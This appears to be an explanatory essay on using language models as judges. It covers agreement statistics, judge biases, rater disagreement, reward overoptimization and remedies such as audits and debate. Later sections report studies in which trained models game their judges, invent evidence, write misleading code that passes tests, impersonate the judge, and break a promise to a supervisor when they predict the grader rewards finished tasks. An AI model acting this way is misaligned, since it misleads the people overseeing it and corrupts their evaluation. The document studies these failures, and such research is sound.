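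*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) says that model judges have become integral to training reward models. In much recent research, the judge gets a rubric, or list of criteria, for each task. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach for work that no program can mark, such as answers to medical questions, and has the model in training write the rubrics too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each answer on every criterion, and a smaller reward model learns to reproduce their median score. Any error that most of those models share therefore becomes part of the reward model's training target.

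*EnGRICH* (2026) gives people a larger role. It extracts criteria from human-written critiques and uses those criteria to train a reward model on a broader set of comparisons that record which answer won but not why.

### Imitating a rater and checking an answer

Whether a model judge needs to resemble people depends on what it is used for. A model that marks arithmetic only has to be correct, even where a typical rater would miss the mistake. But a model that predicts whether users will find a reply rude has to match their reactions, including those that come from misreading the reply. Extra knowledge helps with checking answers but can make a model worse at imitating people. For example, a simulated buyer is less realistic if its choices reflect facts about brand ownership that real buyers may not know.

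Many rating tasks mix predicting which answer people will prefer with checking which answer is correct. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a tax deduction, and raters who don't know the rules prefer a friendly wrong answer to a curt right one. A model judge should choose the wrong answer if its job is to predict those raters' choices, but not if its job is to check accuracy. Developers have to decide which they want, because an instruction to pick the "better" answer doesn't tell the model which job to do.

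The principle about a wise and friendly person is harder to classify. The judge imitates a person no survey could sample, so there are no human answers to compare with the judge's. Developers can still ask real people whether they approve of the resulting behaviour, as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers.

### Why percentage agreement misleads

The simplest test of a model judge is how often it agrees with human raters, but when most answers are acceptable, a judge can score high without detecting any bad ones. Suppose people find 90 of 100 answers acceptable. A judge that always says "acceptable" agrees with them 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 bad answers. A judge that catches 6 of the bad answers and wrongly rejects 4 good ones agrees only 92% of the time.

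Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

The judge that accepts everything would agree 90% of the time by chance, so its kappa is 0. For the other judge, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated both measures for 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, 2,391 comparisons judged by human experts, agreement was between 79% and 85%, but kappa was only between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but the formula doesn't support that, because agreement of 85% with a chance rate of one third gives a kappa of 0.78. Ties are a more likely cause, since the percentages leave out comparisons that the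 experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. With ties included, a kappa of 0.48 would mean agreement of about 65%.

The same judges were also tested on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct rather than which one people prefer. Comparing results on the two sets therefore roughly separates how well a judge imitates human preferences from how well it checks correctness.

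| Judge in Norman and colleagues | Released | Kappa with human preferences | Kappa with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models became about twice as good at checking by this measure and no better at predicting the experts' preferences. The judges may already predict those preferences on MT-Bench as well as one expert predicts another's. Norman and colleagues did not report how well experts do this, so their results can't rule it out. They also switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning to keep the comparison even, which may have lowered its scores. Either way, a high score for checking is weak evidence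 that a judge can imitate people. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on preferences and twentieth on correct answers.

### The survey checks applied to a judge

A model judge that imitates human raters needs a defined population to imitate, just as a survey needs one to sample. Raters might be crowdworkers, doctors or the product's users, and a judge that matches one group may not match another. In the work on Constitutional AI, a small group of researchers wrote the conversations for 438 test comparisons and decided which answers were better. Agreement with those labels shows that a model's judgments of harm match its developers', which may be what the developers want but isn't evidence that they match the public's.

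A model judge should also see what the human raters saw. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers had used SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters saw five summaries together and scored each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency. Later researchers showed model judges one or two summaries at a time and used scales such as 1–3 or 1–100. One prompt left fluency undefined, and another called its opposite "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech. The model judges were therefore given somewhat different tasks from the people whose ratings they were supposed to match.

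The wording of the instructions also matters, partly because it affects how readily a judge declares a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements. The model named a winner in 26% of calls, and a stricter instruction cut this to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the stricter instruction also made the model choose the better answer less often, in 50% of calls instead of 94%. Discouraging guesses in a survey of people involves a similar trade-off.

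As a control, researchers can show the judge two identical answers, which should always tie. Usami and colleagues call a preference between them "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in the dark. In their main test, two Qwen models showed no such preference on any of 102 items, under either a neutral or a strict instruction. Yet they chose the answer marked as better less often under the strict instruction (59% and 79% of the time) than under the neutral one (82% and 87%). In another test, a model passed overall but was right on only 58 of 154 items about following precise instructions.

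Identical answers are an easy control because a judge only has to notice that the texts match. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 identical pairs of ordinary text. When the answers were worded differently but met the same requirements, it named a winner every time, and in 58 of 60 pairs it picked the answer in the same position after the order was swapped. Different but equally good answers are the better control, though researchers first have to establish that they are equally good.

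### Position, length, tone and self-preference

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured many biases with a method much like net confusion. They changed one feature of a comparison that should not matter, measured the share of verdicts that changed, and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the original comparison again. Their October 2026 tests covered GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five newer judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

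Position bias has almost disappeared from the newer judges. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older judges. But the bias persists in decision models, which return probabilities without writing text. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had it, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities cancels the bias but doubles the number of queries.

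A model judge can also give nearly the same answers on repeated runs and still have a strong position bias. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had test–retest reliability of about 0.99. Yet when each pair was shown in both orders, one position won about 62% of the time with Gemini and 69% with Qwen, rather than the 50% expected without position bias.

The evidence on how answer length affects model judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for every judge). Lukassen and colleagues tested padding, which adds words but no content. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five newer judges penalized them enough to reject some better answers. Both results can hold because longer answers in ordinary use often contain more information.

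Tone still affects newer judges about as much as older ones. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Across the study's 12 tests, the five newer language models were no less biased than GPT-4o, averaging 8.6 to 11.3 wrong reactions per 100 compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

Whether these reactions are errors depends on whether the judge is meant to imitate people or to check whether answers are correct. A judge that imitates people should mark down an angry answer if people also dislike it, and should favour longer answers if people do. A judge that checks correctness should ignore both anger and length. Lukassen and colleagues collected no human judgments of the rewritten answers, and they acknowledge that an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear. Their results therefore show what influences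 the judges, but not how far the judges differ from people.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text tended to give their own answers higher scores. But a model's answers may win because they are better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Suppose a judge prefers its own answers in 60% of comparisons, and people who don't know the source prefer them in 57%. Only 3 points would then suggest self-preference, but without the human figure, all 10 points above an even split might look like bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that avoids the problem by using tasks with checkable answers, but this isn't possible for matters of taste.

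Combining several judges may not remove these biases, because judges share errors much as simulated respondents do. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, decision models and newer language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, and the effects of individual prompts on the two groups correlated at 0.95.

### When raters disagree

Agreement statistics usually treat the majority of human raters as correct. That makes sense when a rater has misread a sum, but people can also disagree for good reasons. Whether a joke is offensive, for example, may depend on the reader's culture.

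Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how forcing raters to give a single answer can lead developers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 35 of 100 raters think a joke is clearly toxic, 35 think it clearly isn't, and 30 think either answer is reasonable. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", and those 30 all choose "no", the label becomes "not toxic" by 65 to 35. A model that answers "toxic" is then marked wrong, even though "toxic" and "not toxic" were each acceptable to 65 raters.

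People and models may resolve such cases in opposite directions, and forced choices alone can't reveal this difference. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or at least adding an option such as "maybe". In simulations, one rating per item on a form with such an option was as useful as three on a form without it.

An early version of the study tested five models as judges of toxic comments. In the worst case, the standard method chose a model that performed 34% worse than the best alternative. The final version covered 11 rating tasks and nine models, and the standard method's choice was up to 31% worse.

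The early test also depended on an assumption about missing answers. The comment data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option, so the researchers had to guess how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge and matched people's decisions on 61% of comments, compared with 6% for Mistral Small. If 40% would have, Sonnet matched people on 42% and Mistral Small on 100%. Mistral Small presumably called nearly every comment toxic, and the second assumption made nearly every comment count as toxic. Because the results depend so much on the missing answers, they don't show which model was better.

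The alternative annotator test doesn't solve this problem, because a judge that always sides with the majority can pass it.

### Jury learning

Another approach is to decide openly whose views should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on examples labelled by people from different groups to predict how each of those people would label a new one. A developer specifies a jury, for instance 12 seats with half reserved for women. For each new example, the system repeatedly fills the seats with people from the data who fit the specification, predicts their labels and averages them. The final result is the median of those averages.

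The make-up of the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose 80% of a frequently insulted minority would call a comment toxic, but only 30% of everyone else would. If the minority is a tenth of the population, an average of 35% of a representative jury will call the comment toxic, which is short of a majority. If the developer gives the minority half of the seats, the average rises to 55% and the comment counts as toxic. Jury learning doesn't determine which jury is right, but it requires the developer to choose openly the universe of people whose judgments count. With an ordinary model judge, that universe depends on who happened to label the data.

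Each simulated juror is based on a real person's labels, which provide more information than a persona prompt with an age and an occupation. The verdict still depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the system has few labels from the minority and skews its predictions for them towards the majority's views, adding jurors from that group will change the result less than it should.

### The case for replacing human raters

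Defenders of model judges can reply that human raters are a poor standard. Some of the evidence comes from Chehbouni and colleagues, who cite a review of 20 years of human evaluations of computer-written text that found vague instructions and no shared definitions of the qualities people were rating. But they conclude that matching such ratings proves little, and they think researchers have adopted model judges too quickly. They question the common assumptions that model judges can stand in for human judgment, that they evaluate well, that they can safely take on ever more of the work, and that they save money once all costs are counted.

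The inconsistency of human raters is a strong argument for using a model to check answers, since a tired rater's arithmetic mistakes are not worth reproducing. The best model judges now agree closely with known correct answers, but they still need testing against deliberate tricks. Chehbouni and colleagues describe safety judges that could be misled into passing a harmful answer because it included an apology.

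The argument is weaker for imitation, because some of the inconsistency among raters is real disagreement that the judge is supposed to reproduce. Careless errors are also easier to reduce in people than in a model. If five raters each make independent mistakes on 20% of items, their majority will be wrong on about 6%. If a model misjudges the same 10% of items every time, asking it five times will leave the error at 10%.

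Cost is the best argument for model judges. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the five newer language models cost $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 judgments, and decision models cost $0.02 to $0.20. At the language models' prices, the 182,831 comparisons about harm in Constitutional AI would cost about $57 to $1,330. Human raters paid 50 cents per comparison would cost about $91,000. Chehbouni and colleagues compare the appeal of these savings to the early enthusiasm for Amazon Mechanical Turk, where data quality later declined. But a developer who saved $90,000 could spend a tenth of it on 18,000 human comparisons, enough to measure the judge's errors separately for several groups of raters.

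## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy an imitated rater

Even 18,000 human comparisons measure a judge's errors only on the answers that people saw. Training shifts the system towards writing answers that the judge scores highly, including those the judge overrates.

Confusion surveys rarely have this problem. Seven-Up chose the name Quirst before anyone designed a survey about it, so it couldn't have picked the name to exploit the survey's weaknesses. But if a company ran 200 names through a simulated survey and launched the one with the lowest predicted confusion, the model would probably have underestimated how confusing that name was.

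### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a system writes several answers to one request, and a developer keeps the one that a model judge scores highest. The answers' true quality averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The judge's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. On ordinary answers this judge looks decent, since it is unbiased and its scores correlate at 0.71 with true quality.

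| Answers to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | Error in the winner's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 16 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 59 | 9 |

Half of every gain in score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances *V* and *E*, an answer with score *s* has an expected quality of

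average quality + (*s* − average score) × *V* / (*V* + *E*).

True quality still rises under this rule, but more slowly than the score. It can fall if the judge badly overrates a few answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an impressive invented statistic, and such answers average 30 for quality but 90 for score. A test on 200 ordinary answers would probably include none of them. The highest-scoring of 16 answers would rarely be one, so its average quality would stay near 55. But a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, which would almost certainly score highest. The average quality of the highest-scoring answer would then fall to about 41, worse than an answer picked at random.

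Reinforcement learning can search more thoroughly than this, because the system writes more of whatever scored well in the previous round.

A simpler problem is that a judge can recognise which requests tend to get good answers but be bad at choosing between answers to the same request. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 requests. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between requests. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, partly because GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of pairs. In an easier test with two answers, comparing them directly raised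 the share captured from 21% to 61%.

### Higher scores without better answers

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a developer optimizes harder against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models to imitate it. They then either selected answers that the small models scored highly or trained a model to produce such answers, and scored the results with the large model. As optimization increased, the large model's scores rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

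For picking the best of many answers, the large model's score followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* are constants and *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's original ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the *d* inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. But no person judged any of these answers. The study measured the gap between one imitation and a better one.

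*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for training methods that use human preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the damage to how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Their formula closely fitted results from newer models, but the "true" scores again came from another large model.

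In some cases, accuracy does not improve even early in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths, rewarding answers that a model judge accepted. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A stronger judge accepted one solution that was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Training was short, however, and even rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger model's accuracy by only about 5 points and did not detectably raise the smaller model's.

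Across Wang's 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training still tended to accept fewer wrong answers at the end (a correlation of −0.69). However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges with fairly similar agreement on a fixed test could have very different effects in training. Training with judges that did not reason before scoring produced the familiar pattern of rising rewards and falling quality. Systems trained with reasoning judges kept scoring well with a stronger judge, but they did so by learning to produce outputs that deceived it. These outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, so a second model judge would not have exposed the problem. GPT-4.1 preferred a small Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

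### When people approve the wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice what a reward model misses, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a version of DeepSeek Coder wrote programs.

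For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they built an imitated rater by hand. A pilot study had found that people usually tried two or three simple inputs, so the imitated rater approved any program that passed the two simplest tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the human ceiling of 0.63, which is the correlation between one person and another.

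After the model was trained, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers without knowing whether they came from the original or the trained model. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward in Wen and colleagues | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
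|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. On the programming task, the trained model's faulty code was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, including tests not used in training.

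The time limits probably made the reading result worse. At an ordinary speed, people could read perhaps a fifth of the passage in three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. But they didn't become careless, as they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the imitated raters were the cause, not reinforcement learning in general.

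### Working out what the grader wants

Training can lead a system to exploit a judge's weak spots even if the system has no notion that a judge exists. A more capable system might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking system behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

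The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. If the copies then behaved differently, each in the direction its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader. They used training instead of putting the same claims in a prompt, which would have been easier, because models often treat such a prompt as a possible test.

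They applied the method to four stages in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using versions without safety training. They began with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership, but their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The rise was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

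The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after documents taught it that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after documents taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

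These versions of o3 were never products, and safety training might have changed the result. The invented documents may also have affected the early and late versions differently, though Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found none that fitted. If the trend is general, training against an imitated rater is riskier. A system that acts on what it predicts its grader will reward may learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. It may also be honest in a safety test only because it predicts that the tester is looking for honesty.

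### The dilemma of faithful imitation

A language model simulating a confusion survey has to copy people's mistakes, but if a judge used in training approves the same wrong answers that people do, the trained system will produce more of them. If the judge rejects those answers, perhaps because it knows more than people do, its approval is no longer evidence that people would approve, and developers need some other reason to trust it.

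Wen's imitated programmer is an example of the first case. It closely matched how people checked code, and the system learned to get past both the imitation and the people. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a mathematical argument that this can happen whenever evaluators see only part of what a system did, because feedback then rewards looking successful. For example, a robot hand that stops in front of a ball gets a good rating because it seems, from the evaluator's position, to have grasped the ball.

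In the second case, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared how accurately people and persona-prompted models judged factual claims after reading a debate. The people were right 70.1% of the time, and the best persona-prompted models 78.5%. Those models would be the better choice for checking the claims, but using their accuracy to predict people's would give an estimate about 8 percentage points too high.

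The dilemma arises when people would change their minds with more time or information, such as when they judge whether a summary of a long report is fair. It doesn't arise when a judge only has to predict people's tastes or check a sum. In the hard cases, developers want the verdict people would reach after careful study. They can sometimes get it by giving people more time. The answer key for Wen's reading task, for example, came from people who had no time limit.

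### Predicting which answers will mislead people

A faithful imitation of a human rater might still be useful if developers stopped training the system to win its approval. They could pair it with a second judge that checks facts, and in effect run a confusion survey on the system's outputs. If the checker finds an answer wrong and the imitation predicts that 70% of people would accept it, the answer is dangerous because, unlike an obvious blunder, it would probably mislead most people.

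There appears to be no published test of such a predictor as a working safeguard. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory for a related idea, modeling what evaluators believe a system did and interpreting their feedback accordingly, but acknowledges that modeling those beliefs precisely is unrealistic. The best practical evidence is again Wen's imitated programmer, which predicted people's verdicts well using only two simple tests. It required a pilot study of how people check code, and a new kind of task would need its own pilot study.

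Other evidence is less encouraging. In the exam study described earlier, even GPT-4.1 was only moderately good at predicting which questions students would find hard. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. An earlier version had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but theirs was little better than chance on the misleading programs that ordinary training had produced. A predictor of human confusion should therefore be tested on errors that arose in training as well as those that researchers planted.

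If developers penalised predicted confusion during training, they would select for misleading answers that the predictor missed, which would recreate the original problem. It seems safer to keep the predictor out of training and use it to choose which answers human auditors examine.

### Fresh audits and judges that verify

The most direct remedy is to have people check the trained system's answers instead of relying on checks made before training. This catches any decline that people can see. Wen and colleagues warn that it may miss other declines, because developers who look at a few examples can be fooled like anyone else.

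Some auditors can't find most errors even when they are looking for them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Suppose auditors with the same rates check 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. They will flag 88 wrong answers and 80 right ones, or 16.8% of the total. A developer who knows both rates can recover the true figure:

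(16.8 − 10) / (44 − 10) = 20%.

Now suppose training has made the errors more convincing, so that auditors catch only 25% of them. They will flag 13% of the answers, and the same calculation will give an error rate of about 9%. The system will seem more accurate, but its errors will just be harder to detect. The developer therefore needs to establish independently whether some of the trained system's answers are correct, and include those answers in the audit.

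Another remedy is a judge that works out the answer itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about maths answers. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was that low because Zhou had suppressed the models' reasoning, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was much smaller when they could reason. Adding judges from other companies helped little, since a panel whose members all had to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

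When the judge was told to solve the problem and compare results, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted only 1.2%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false approval rate can't exceed its own error rate, about 7% here. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, false approvals stayed at zero.

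This works well for questions with one short answer that the judge can usually find. It doesn't help with tact or clarity, where there is no answer to match, and it offers little protection once the system can solve problems that its judge can't.

### Debate with stand-in judges

Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the system being judged. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, the judge should choose the right answer more often after a debate than after a consultancy.

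*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine sets of questions, with weaker models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It also improved on letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise made little or no consistent difference. The paper calls for comparisons with human judges.

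Using debate in training might counter the selection of flattering errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, its rewards rose while its accuracy eventually fell, and most of its answers came to include text that impersonated the judge or another participant. When a critic attacked each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%.

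The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won nearly every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. They think a critic will fool the judge unless the rules prevent it. All the problems were mathematical, and no people judged the debates.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about obscure technologies. In the main condition, their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy left it near 50%. Models were less consistent as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and the small Gemma 3 fell from 72% to 48%.

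The contrast in the title is stronger than these figures justify. The percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, which is too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. A group that starts at 41% can also improve by becoming unsure and guessing, but the consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its score. Several of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier studies that found no overall benefit from simple forms of assistance, although in one of them, arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong.

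Carro and colleagues also tried to make the models start with people's mistakes by prompting them to hold a false general belief about each technology. With this kind of prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. A developer who tested debate on only one of these stand-ins could conclude that it entrenches mistakes or that it corrects them, depending on the model.
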